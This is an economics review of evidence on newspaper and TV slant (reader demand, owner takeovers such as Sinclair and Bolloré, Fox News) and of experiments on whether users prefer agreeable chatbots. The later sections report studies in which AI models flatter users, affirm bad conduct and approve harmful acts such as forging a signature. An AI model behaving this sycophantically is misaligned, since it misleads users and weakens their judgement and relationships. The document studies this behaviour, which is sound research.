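A town might vote Republican because its newspaper is conservative. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance between 1972 and 1998 as an instrument for the local vote. Churchgoing predicts a town's vote well, and a newspaper's slant in 2005 can't have caused it. Using only the differences in voting that churchgoing predicts, they found that 10 extra points of Republican vote raised slant by 0.016, almost the same as their estimate without the instrument. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.028.

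Churchgoing might also affect the index without affecting how people vote. The Republican list includes "stem cell" and "ten commandments", subjects that may interest religious readers of either party. A newspaper that covers these subjects for its churchgoing readers is still responding to demand, but that demand comes from their interests rather than their politics.

Later work also supports the view that readers' tastes influence newspapers' slant. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) reports that local newspapers changed their slant after outside events shifted the politics of their home counties. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different towns in a single year.

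Another possible explanation is that reporters come from the town they write for, share its politics and slant the news accordingly, whatever the readers want. Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt that this matters much, because newspapers can hire from elsewhere. Nearly 40% of college-educated journalists work in a different region from the one where they went to college. Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose staff live in the capital, also matched the politics of readers back home.

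By Gentzkow and Shapiro's rough calculation, a typical newspaper spends the equivalent of about 10% of its variable profit on reporters and editors, and would lose 18% of that profit if its slant were one standard deviation from the most profitable level. If local staff would slant the newspaper that far, it would do better to hire staff willing to write what readers want, unless they cost over 180% more than local staff.

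More recent evidence suggests a larger role for journalists. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) followed journalists who moved between American newspapers from 2013 to 2018. If the newspaper alone determined a journalist's slant, a move should change it by the full difference between the old newspaper and the new one. On average, it changed by 77% of that difference. Boxell and colleagues estimate that journalists account for 14% of the variation in average slant between newspapers, which they describe as broadly similar to the 20% that Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) attribute to readers.

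The two percentages are hard to compare because the studies measured slant differently. Boxell and colleagues trained a language model on news articles that politicians had shared, and its scores matched human judgements better than a phrase-based measure did. They caution that a journalist may keep the same sources or area of expertise when she changes jobs, which can look like political preference. Still, their result suggests that a study of owners alone can miss part of the supply side.

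### Noise and missing owners

Even the 20% for readers is a share of measured slant, which includes the errors in the index. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the index to members of Congress, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual ideology. The square of 0.61 is 0.37, so about 37% of the variation in scores reflected ideology and the other 63% was noise. If the index is equally noisy for newspapers, the shares of true slant are much larger:

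readers: 20% / 0.37 ≈ 54%

owners: 4% / 0.37 ≈ 11%

Readers' politics would then explain about half of the real differences between newspapers. But the uncertainty about owners grows too. Given the standard error, owners could explain up to about 13% of measured slant, or about 35% of true slant. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Media Bias* (2015) quotes a summary of the study saying that two newspapers with the same owner "look no more similar in their slant" than two with different owners. That fairly describes the best estimate, but the study could have missed a moderate owner effect.

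Nobody knows whether the 63% applies to newspapers. They use the phrases thousands of times a year, which should reduce random error, but a phrase that identifies a politician's party may reveal less about a reporter. The rescaling also assumes that the errors are unrelated to readers and owners. If newspapers in Republican regions print more Republican phrases because of local events, some of the error is already counted in the readers' share.

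The method can't detect the influence of an owner with only one newspaper in the sample, because there is no second newspaper to compare it with. The sample included 83 such newspapers. Their owners may be the most likely to impose their views, because a family that runs its hometown newspaper can supervise it more closely than Gannett can supervise 91. Any influence these owners had would be part of the unexplained variation.

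Owners may also buy newspapers that already match their politics. If a conservative chain buys newspapers that are unusually conservative for their towns, those newspapers will resemble each other even if the chain changes nothing. This would make owners look more influential than they are, so it can't explain why their estimated effect is small. If a conservative owner buys newspapers in conservative towns, his influence could instead be mistaken for that of his readers. Comparing newspapers with the same owner largely rules this out as an explanation of the readers' effect, because it removes any tilt that the owner applies to all his newspapers.

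Gentzkow and Shapiro left out the four national newspapers in their original sample, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *Christian Science Monitor*, because those newspapers have no local market. Dropping four newspapers out of 433 hardly changes the averages, but it means the result applies only to local dailies, and an owner who wanted to influence national politics would have more reason to use a national newspaper than one in Spartanburg.

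### A bias that all owners share

If every newspaper owner in America pushed their newspapers 0.02 to the right, co-owned newspapers would look no more alike than any others, and the estimated share of the variation in slant due to owners would be zero. The push would appear only in the gap between the average newspaper's actual slant and its profit-maximizing slant.

That gap was small, but the estimate depends on the demand model being right. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the appeal of other news sources, such as television, doesn't vary with a zip code's politics. If Fox News particularly appealed to Republicans, they would read fewer newspapers of every kind. In the model, this would look like demand for more conservative newspapers, so the estimated profit-maximizing slant would be too far to the right. The average newspaper would then be further to the right of its true profit-maximizing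 slant than estimated.

The instrument used to estimate demand is also fairly weak. Its F statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 8.79, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, show that even 10 is too lenient. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Lee and colleagues find that this cutoff keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% in all circumstances only if F is above 104.7. If F is only known to exceed 10, the estimate must be at least 3.43 times its standard error. Gentzkow and Shapiro's demand estimate is 3.2 times its standard error, so it meets neither standard.

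These standards guard against the worst case, and the simpler comparison without the instrument also found that readers prefer like-minded newspapers. The existence of that preference is therefore more certain than its size. The shares for readers and owners don't depend on the instrument, because they come from local votes and from the resemblance between co-owned newspapers. The profit-maximizing slant and the estimated cost of departing from it do depend on the instrument.

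The estimate of that loss rose from about 3% of circulation in an early version of the study, summarized in NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), to 18% in a later version. In their supplement, Gentzkow and Shapiro attribute the increase mainly to dropping zip codes where a newspaper sold no copies, which their new demand model couldn't include. The 18% has a standard error of 10 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or nearly 40%. With the earlier figure, staff who wrote what readers wanted would have needed to cost only 36% more than local staff, rather than 180% more, for the local staff's politics to prevail.

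In the 2007 version of their paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated that 10 extra points of Republican vote should raise a profit-seeking newspaper's slant by 0.010. The actual rise was 0.015. They couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance. If it is real, newspapers in Republican towns are more conservative than is profitable, and those in Democratic towns are more liberal. This could happen because local editors share their town's politics, or because the index wrongly counts some local subjects as slant. In either case, part of the 20% credited to readers' preferences would have another cause.

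An average over a year's news can also hide an owner's influence on particular subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study that found more favourable coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act in newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from it. Most readers probably cared little about telecommunications rules, so an owner could slant that coverage without losing many of them.

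## Later evidence from takeovers, channel numbers and readers' choices

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared hundreds of newspapers in a single year. Other researchers have followed individual outlets that changed owners. An outlet has the same audience the day after a sale, so a sudden change in its coverage probably comes from the new owner. But the new owner may be trying to attract viewers whom the old one neglected. Audience figures help to check this, because demand does not easily explain a change that drives viewers away.

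### When an outlet changes hands

Rupert Murdoch, whose company already owned Fox News, bought the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2007. In *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, Archer and Clinton (2017) measured the share of front-page stories about politics in the *Journal* and in the *New York Times*, which had the same events to cover. The share rose from 30% before the sale to 47% after it at the *Journal*, and from 60% to 67% at the *Times*. The *Journal*'s 17-point rise was therefore about 10 points larger than the *Times*'s, a difference-in-differences estimate of the change that the events of the period don't explain.

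The 2008 presidential election can't account for the result, which is about the same when campaign stories are excluded. The financial crisis might explain some of it. By late 2008 much business news was about bailouts and regulators, which could have pushed a business newspaper towards politics more than it pushed a general newspaper.

The *Journal*'s circulation was flat between 2007 and 2008, while that of the *Times* fell by 3.6%. Archer and Clinton leave open whether Murdoch had a personal taste for politics or realized that readers wanted more of it. They measured how much politics the *Journal* covered, but not which side the coverage favoured.

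The French businessman Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ Group, which includes the news channel CNews, in 2015. CNews then moved clearly to the right. According to *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), radical-right guests had 7.4% of the channel's airtime in 2013–14, and their share had risen by nearly 15 percentage points by 2019–20. Hosts were more likely to leave the channels that had been further to the left before the takeover.

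A later version of the study, by Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Bias in the Media*, used salary records to follow the journalists. Many left, but those who stayed mostly adapted to the new editorial line, and this cost Bolloré almost nothing. In Baron's theory, journalists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to slant, so an owner who takes that freedom away should have to pay them more. Cagé and colleagues attribute the low cost to journalists' weak bargaining power in an industry in crisis.

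After the change, CNews became one of the most-watched news channels in France, so Bolloré may have both imposed his politics and found an unserved public. Stéphane Sitbon-Gomez, head of programming at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, suspects another motive. ThePrint quotes him as saying that Bolloré attacks public broadcasting in the hope that a government of the far-right National Rally would give him more licences. Bolloré says he is not at war with public broadcasters.

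The clearest evidence on audiences comes from American local television. In September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a company with a conservative reputation, completed its purchase of a smaller company's stations. Ten of them, in seven local markets, produced their own news. In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared changes in these stations' newscasts with changes at other stations in the same markets. Relative to the other stations, the ten stations increased national politics' share of airtime by about 3 percentage points, a quarter of its usual share, and reduced local politics' share by about 1.5 points. Their national political coverage also moved right by about one standard deviation on an index built like Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

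The new coverage didn't bring in viewers. The stations lost about 600 households per newscast relative to their competitors, and a typical newscast had about 25,000. The loss is small enough that it could be chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households. These figures cover only the first few months. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households than other stations in their markets. Its approach may lose viewers over time, or Sinclair may have bought stations that were already weak.

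Sinclair, as the owner, caused the change, whether its motive was political or financial. It can produce a segment once and broadcast it on all its stations, which is cheaper than paying local reporters. Martin and McCrain found that it also gave more time to scandals involving Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down. Cost savings explain the shift to national news better than the shift to the right, since a centrally produced segment could have been neutral.

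Martin told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he wanted to know whether these changes were specific to Sinclair or followed from consolidation in general. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2025) studied purchases by the three largest American television groups. All three groups increased advertising during local newscasts. The purchases had large effects on local coverage, but in different directions. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politics by about 10%, according to Chicago Booth Review. Viewers hardly reacted to these changes. If viewers tolerate either more or less local news, owners have considerable freedom to decide how much to air.

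### Fox News and its channel number

Takeovers provide little evidence of how strongly viewers prefer one slant to another. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated both viewers' tastes and the choices made by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Tastes are hard to estimate because conservatives may choose Fox, but watching Fox may also make people conservative.

To separate the two, Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number as an instrument, since people watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox's number in a town depended on when the local company signed its contracts and upgraded its equipment. The number was unrelated to how the area had voted in 1996. It also didn't predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox. Satellite services used a separate, nationwide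 channel list, so if Fox had received low cable numbers in the places that liked it most, satellite subscribers there would have watched it more too.

Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. This extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers drawn in by the lower number.

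Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views and those views drift towards what they watch. In the model, all three channels would have drawn their largest audiences with a slant near the centre. Moving there would have raised Fox's average weekly viewing by 5 minutes in 2000 and by 35 minutes in 2008, when the actual average was around 60 minutes. By this estimate, Fox gave up roughly a third of its potential viewing in 2008. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study, by contrast, was close to its most profitable slant. Fox's actual slant was near the one that would win the most votes for Republicans, and by 2008 it was slightly beyond it.

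This looks like an owner accepting a smaller audience in return for influence, but Martin and Yurukoglu don't draw that conclusion, because ratings are not profits. In 2015, Fox received 64% of its revenue from the fees cable companies pay to carry it, and they probably pay more for a channel that differs from its rivals. Competing newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model move apart for a similar reason, even though their owners' politics play no part. MSNBC moved to the left from about 2006 as a business strategy, although Martin and Yurukoglu's model puts its largest audience near the centre. Either that strategy was a mistake, or a distinct political identity earns money in ways that the model leaves out.

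If watching Fox moves people to the right, and people further to the right want more conservative news, then some of the demand that Fox serves today comes from its earlier broadcasts. In a simulation over ten years, Martin and Yurukoglu found that viewers' opinions split into separate camps when people had a taste for like-minded news, and stayed in one broad group when they had none. A researcher who measured viewers' tastes only at the end would miss that the channels had helped to create them.

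### What readers choose

People who read like-minded news may enjoy agreement, or they may think such outlets are more accurate. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tried to separate these motives with two experiments on about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

In the first experiment, participants read that the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office had studied a proposed $15 minimum wage. The office estimated that the law would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that mentioned only the job losses and another that gave both figures. The researchers described the first article to half the participants and the second to the rest, then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter with stories from the *Herald*. The second experiment used the same design with a Republican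 healthcare plan, and its one-sided article left out the figure that favoured Republicans.

The table compares people who heard about a one-sided article with people who heard about a balanced one. Between 16% and 19% of those who heard about the balanced article signed up for the newsletter.

| Voters | Side favoured by the article | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups (percentage points) |
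|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Republican | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden | Democratic | −0.72 | −2.6 (may be chance) |
| Trump | Democratic | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Trump | Republican | −0.17 | +0.5 (may be chance) |

Readers seem to have cared about both accuracy and confirmation. Sign-ups did not fall in every row, as they should have if only accuracy mattered, or rise when the article favoured the reader's own side, as they should have if only confirmation mattered. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy has a weight of 0.41 in the decision and confirmation 0.59, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out equal weights.

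The result for Trump voters is weaker evidence than it looks. They hardly thought worse of the *Herald*'s accuracy when it favoured Republicans, so even a reader who wanted only the truth would have had little reason to turn the newsletter down. The result for Biden voters is better evidence. When the newspaper favoured Democrats, their opinion of its accuracy fell almost as much as when it favoured Republicans, but their sign-ups fell less than a third as much. They apparently accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for a slant they agreed with. However, the newsletter was free and covered economic policy, and people may choose differently when they pay for news or depend on it.

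Participants in that study could only accept or refuse what the newspaper offered. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, let people set the slant themselves. They built a news app that used AI to rewrite Associated Press stories while keeping the events and main facts the same. Users moved sliders to choose a version, and the researchers paid them to use the app for ten days.

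Some users could choose a liberal or a conservative version instead of the regular one, which was the default. They spent 37% of their time on the regular version. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. Other users were offered a "facts only" version in place of the two political ones. They spent 46% of their time on it and 18% on the regular version. So there is a good deal of demand for slant, but users spent most of their reading time elsewhere. The patterns were similar after the payments stopped.

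No user could choose between "facts only" and a partisan version, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would give up a slant they like for a plainer account. The app also described "facts only" as less opinionated and focused on the facts, which makes it sound like the responsible choice. People who volunteer to test an AI news app may also not be typical readers.

Another group of users each received one version at random, without a label. They spent about as long on the slanted and negative versions as on the others, but were less satisfied with them. Users who could choose spent 2% of their time on the negative version. Someone who looked only at reading time in the group without a choice would have concluded that people don't mind negative or slanted news. These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between an impulsive and a reflective self.

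Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found a similar gap on Facebook. The news pages their 3,000 participants followed were more partisan and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. The researchers showed some participants a list of popular outlets they could follow or unfollow with one click. Of the people who saw the list without any new information, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. Their selections became less slanted on average and closer to what they had said they wanted, and the changes were still there four weeks later. Information about outlets' reliability had no detectable effect without the list.

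Most participants had apparently never chosen their news pages carefully. They had followed suggestions from friends and Facebook, then left their selections unchanged. The list featured the most popular outlets, which may explain some of the move away from partisan pages. But what people consume on a platform is an unreliable measure of what they want, and part of the apparent demand for slant comes from how the platform presents the choice.

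### Why owners mattered so little among newspapers

Sinclair moved its new stations by a whole standard deviation, while Gentzkow and Shapiro attributed only about 4% of the variation in newspapers' slant to owners. Both findings can be right. Suppose that one newspaper in 20 belongs to an owner who pushes it one standard deviation to the right, and that no other owner interferes. The share of the variation due to owners is then:

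0.05 × (1 − 0.05) × 1² ≈ 5%

An owner can therefore have a large effect on his own outlets, but that effect may explain very little about the industry. Gentzkow and Shapiro's method would also have missed any such owner with only one newspaper or a national one.

Researchers studied Murdoch, Bolloré and Sinclair partly because people suspected them of having political aims. Gannett, the largest chain in the newspaper study, was a more ordinary corporation. The takeovers are therefore evidence of what a determined owner can do, but the newspaper study is a better guide to what owners usually did.

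Slant also costs some owners more than others. In 2005 a local daily often had no close rival, but it needed readers of every political view in its town, so straying from the most profitable slant was probably expensive. A national channel can survive on a small share of a large country's population. Sinclair's stations are local, but their newscasts also include weather, sport and crime, which may keep people watching when they dislike the politics. The chatbot market has a few large providers and resembles national television more than local dailies, so the newspaper result offers little reassurance about chatbots that carry their makers' views.

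Timing may account for some of the remaining difference. A takeover study covers an owner's first months or years, before the audience has fully responded. A comparison of established newspapers covers owners who have had decades to learn what readers buy, or to sell papers they had mismanaged. Such corrections can be slow, and they may never happen if the owner saves more on production than he loses in advertising. Sinclair kept expanding even though its older stations had fewer viewers than their competitors.

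## Experiments on whether users want a chatbot to agree

Television station owners can change the news freely if viewers hardly react. Whether AI companies have the same freedom depends on how much their users care about agreement. Researchers have begun to test this with chatbots that agree with people to different degrees, and the results appear to conflict. People preferred the more agreeable chatbot in most of the experiments, but Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for the less agreeable one.

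### How often chatbots and people approve

In March 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. They gave the models about 3,000 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit, and recorded whether each answer approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

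According to the study, the models approved "49% more often than humans", which appears to be a difference in percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%. The models' average works out at 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported the 49% as a relative difference, saying that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

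Cheng, Lee and colleagues also tested the models on two more sets of messages, where approval was more clearly a mistake. The second set was 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other readers. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The third set described harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models approved of 47% of them. The published 49% is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, with the human rate taken as zero for the second and third sets.

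Most answers to the advice requests neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and the approval rates leave these answers out. The counts in the earlier version make it possible to put them back:

| | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did and disapproved about a sixth as often. Much of the gap between 39% and 87% therefore comes from how rarely the models disapproved.

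### Support or condemnation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post. In one post, a man staying at his brother's house at Christmas tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit's readers had decided that he was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had answered that he wasn't. Some participants read an answer that took the author's side, and others read one that blamed him. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

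People whom the chatbot supported became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the live conversations, they scored about 1 point higher on a 7-point scale for believing they were right than people whom the chatbot blamed, and half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 50% of those who had read a supportive answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

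Participants also preferred the supportive chatbot. After the live conversations, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points (9%) higher on a 7-point scale. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points (13%) higher, and they trusted it 8 to 9% more.

The alternative was an unusually harsh chatbot, instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conflicts, in which a reasonable person could defend either side, so many participants had good grounds for thinking that the critical chatbot was wrong. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to condemnation. The preference was modest for such an extreme contrast. Judging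 from the percentages, the critical chatbot still scored about 5 out of 7 for quality.

In the second experiment, participants read the same answers, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Receiving support raised the stated likelihood of returning by 0.96 points, somewhat more than believing that the adviser was human, which raised it by 0.67.

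Friendliness may provide some of what people get from agreement. In the first experiment, half the answers had the tone of a close friend and the rest were impersonal. Support raised participants' trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the tone was impersonal, and hardly at all when it was friendly. Sun and Wang (2025) also varied a chatbot's tone and agreement separately, in a study of attitudes to self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement increased trust when the chatbot did not also flatter the user. If tone and agreement are partial substitutes, a provider could satisfy some of the demand for sycophancy with a friendly tone.

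### Politics and personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in political conversations. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Some participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot instructed either to validate their view or to question it. In the first two experiments, another group talked to an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

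Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, some validating chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's side, while others offered validation without any facts. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making participants' opinions more extreme, but the validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that participants wanted validation itself, and not only good arguments for their side.

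The comparison here was again with a chatbot that opposed the user. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral alternative. A second AI step removed any remaining validating language from GPT-4o's ordinary answers. The resulting answers were probably less agreeable than those of the chatbots most people use.

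In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three chatbots, without knowing how the chatbots differed. One supported the user's view, one was neutral, and one challenged the user. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) picked the supportive chatbot, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

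This is the best evidence that people want more agreement than a neutral chatbot provides, but almost half of the participants preferred a chatbot that did not take their side. Each conversation lasted only three rounds, and participants had little reason to think hard about their choice, since it didn't commit them to anything.

The preference persisted with more use. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to either a supportive or a neutral chatbot for 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the supportive chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers chose topics that made support risky, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the results may exaggerate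 how different the two chatbots would seem in everyday use.

### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann studied more impersonal decisions. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how much tax someone owed. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without any chat, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the second was also told to help users feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted up to four minutes. Of the considerations each chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning for the ordinary version and 77% for the more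 sycophantic one.

The researchers wanted to know whether the chats pushed people with opposite leanings further apart. They put all 30 decisions on a common scale, in standard deviations, and calculated:

change in the gap = shift among those leaning up − shift among those leaning down

Here "up" means towards the higher choice, such as giving the stranger more. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people leaning up chose 0.113 lower than they would have without a chat, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher:

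−0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

The gap was 1.03 without a chat, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the gap would widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat.

This is probably because the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still mentioned points the user had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. People who return to a sycophantic chatbot may therefore want its information and merely put up with the sycophancy.

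After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later decision. The table compares the more sycophantic version with the ordinary one and, for scale, the two models behind the chatbots, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o.

| Measure | More sycophantic vs ordinary | GPT-5.2 vs GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
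| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again (percentage points) | −1.5 | +5.6 |

People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less on every measure. The effect on their choices is statistically weak and could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 0.1, but that range rules out a large gain in popularity from extra sycophancy. The difference between the two models was nearly four times as large as this effect, so participants' choices did respond to things they cared about.

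The more sycophantic version also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary version did, but they found it less useful. They apparently didn't think the advice was good just because it reassured them.

Participants knew their choices could have consequences, but these were small. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out one choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, and it affected a single conversation of a few minutes. People who asked for a different chatbot got both a different model and different instructions, so they were comparing the chatbot they had just used with an unknown one.

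A more serious limitation is that the experiment did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best, but their results are equally consistent with users wanting less validation than they now get.

### A taste for agreement or a mistake about quality

Some experimental evidence suggests that people enjoy agreement, and some suggests that they mistake it for quality. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who picked the supportive chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. That looks like a taste for agreement, as does people's enjoyment of fact-free validation in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

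On the other hand, Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased, and some of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' participants praised the supportive chatbot as objective or fair. About 7% of people who talked to it mentioned such qualities, nearly the same share as for the critical chatbot. Such users may have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion.

People may also choose a chatbot for something they didn't set out to get from it. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people in advance what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, they considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. Other participants then rated the supportive chatbot higher than the neutral one on these qualities, but no higher on practical advice and new perspectives.

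Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment to measure separately how much users like agreement and how much they mistake it for accuracy. They planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions. On 30 of the questions, participants would see an AI's answer, estimate how likely it was to be correct, and rate it out of five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and the other half afterwards.

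Someone who doesn't know the correct answer may give more stars for agreement because he enjoys it or because it makes the AI seem accurate. Once he knows whether the AI was right, agreement tells him nothing more about its accuracy. Any extra stars for agreement must then come from something else, most obviously enjoyment. Suppose that participants gave these average ratings to wrong answers (the numbers are invented):

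| | AI agreed with the user | AI disagreed | Extra stars for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated before learning the truth | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rated after learning the truth | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Of the 1.5 extra stars, 0.5 would reflect a taste for agreement and 1.0 would come from mistaking agreement for accuracy. If all the demand came from that mistake, the figure in the bottom right would be zero. It could even be negative if people resented an assistant for repeating their error.

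The experiment randomizes the AI's answers so that agreement and accuracy vary separately. When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees 45% of the time in one version of the experiment and 25% in the other, but it gives the correct answer about equally often in both (44% and 47%). Half the participants answer questions on mathematics and English, and the other half answer questions about American social groups, about which people often have false beliefs. Comparing the two halves should show whether people want more agreement when politics is involved.

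One difficulty is that agreement is tied to whether the participant was right. When the AI gives the correct answer, it agrees with participants who were right and disagrees with those who were wrong. Someone who has just learned that he was right may rate everything more generously. The design also produces cases where the participant and the AI are both wrong, sometimes with the same answer and sometimes with different ones. The cleanest comparison would use only these cases and test whether participants give the AI more stars when its answer matches theirs.

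Caprini and colleagues planned to collect their data in May 2026 and do not appear to have published results yet. In their registration, they mention a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations, which is large, but they don't state whether people rewarded agreement or punished it. Even a clear result would apply only to questions with a correct answer, so finding out whether users want a chatbot to approve of their conduct will require a different test.

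### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared, what people talked about, and how the researchers measured preference.

| Study | Alternative to the more agreeable chatbot | Subject | Measure of preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | One that blamed the user | Personal conflicts | Ratings and stated intention to return | More agreeable preferred |
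| Rathje and colleagues | One that questioned the user's view | Politics | Enjoyment and perceived bias | More agreeable preferred |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One neutral and one challenging | Personal advice | Stated choice among three | More agreeable preferred by 55% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One typical of current models | Mostly economic decisions | Ratings, and a choice with a 1% chance of taking effect | Less agreeable slightly preferred |

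The biggest reason the results differ is probably that the studies compared different levels of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues checked that their supportive chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they were comparing roughly the current level of agreement with a much lower one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the current level with a higher one. Both results can hold if people prefer the current level to either extreme.

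The subject of the conversation may also matter. An investor who hears only arguments for his favourite fund may lose money, while someone who is told he was right in a quarrel with a friend suffers no immediate harm. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects like the quarrel. Their participants were less keen to use a chatbot for moral decisions than for other kinds, and keener when a question had a correct answer, which suggests that they mainly wanted information.

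The difference in measures is less important than it looks, because the unpaid ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment agreed in direction with the choice that might take effect. There was no sign that people claim to want honesty but choose flattery when it counts, or that they praise flattery but avoid it when something depends on their choice. None of the studies measured whether people cancel a subscription or switch to a competitor, which a company would care about most.

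### A hump-shaped demand curve

Together, the results suggest that a chatbot's appeal first rises and then falls as it becomes more agreeable. Demand follows the same pattern in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of newspaper readers, where a newspaper's value to a reader falls with the square of the distance between its slant and the reader's ideal slant.

Suppose this also holds for chatbots and all users mind a mismatch equally. If agreement is the share of a chatbot's considerations that support the user's leaning, Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots are at 62% and 77%. Because the curve is symmetrical, users would prefer the chatbot closer to their ideal point. A preference for the chatbot at 62% would mean only that the average ideal point is below about 70%, halfway between the two.

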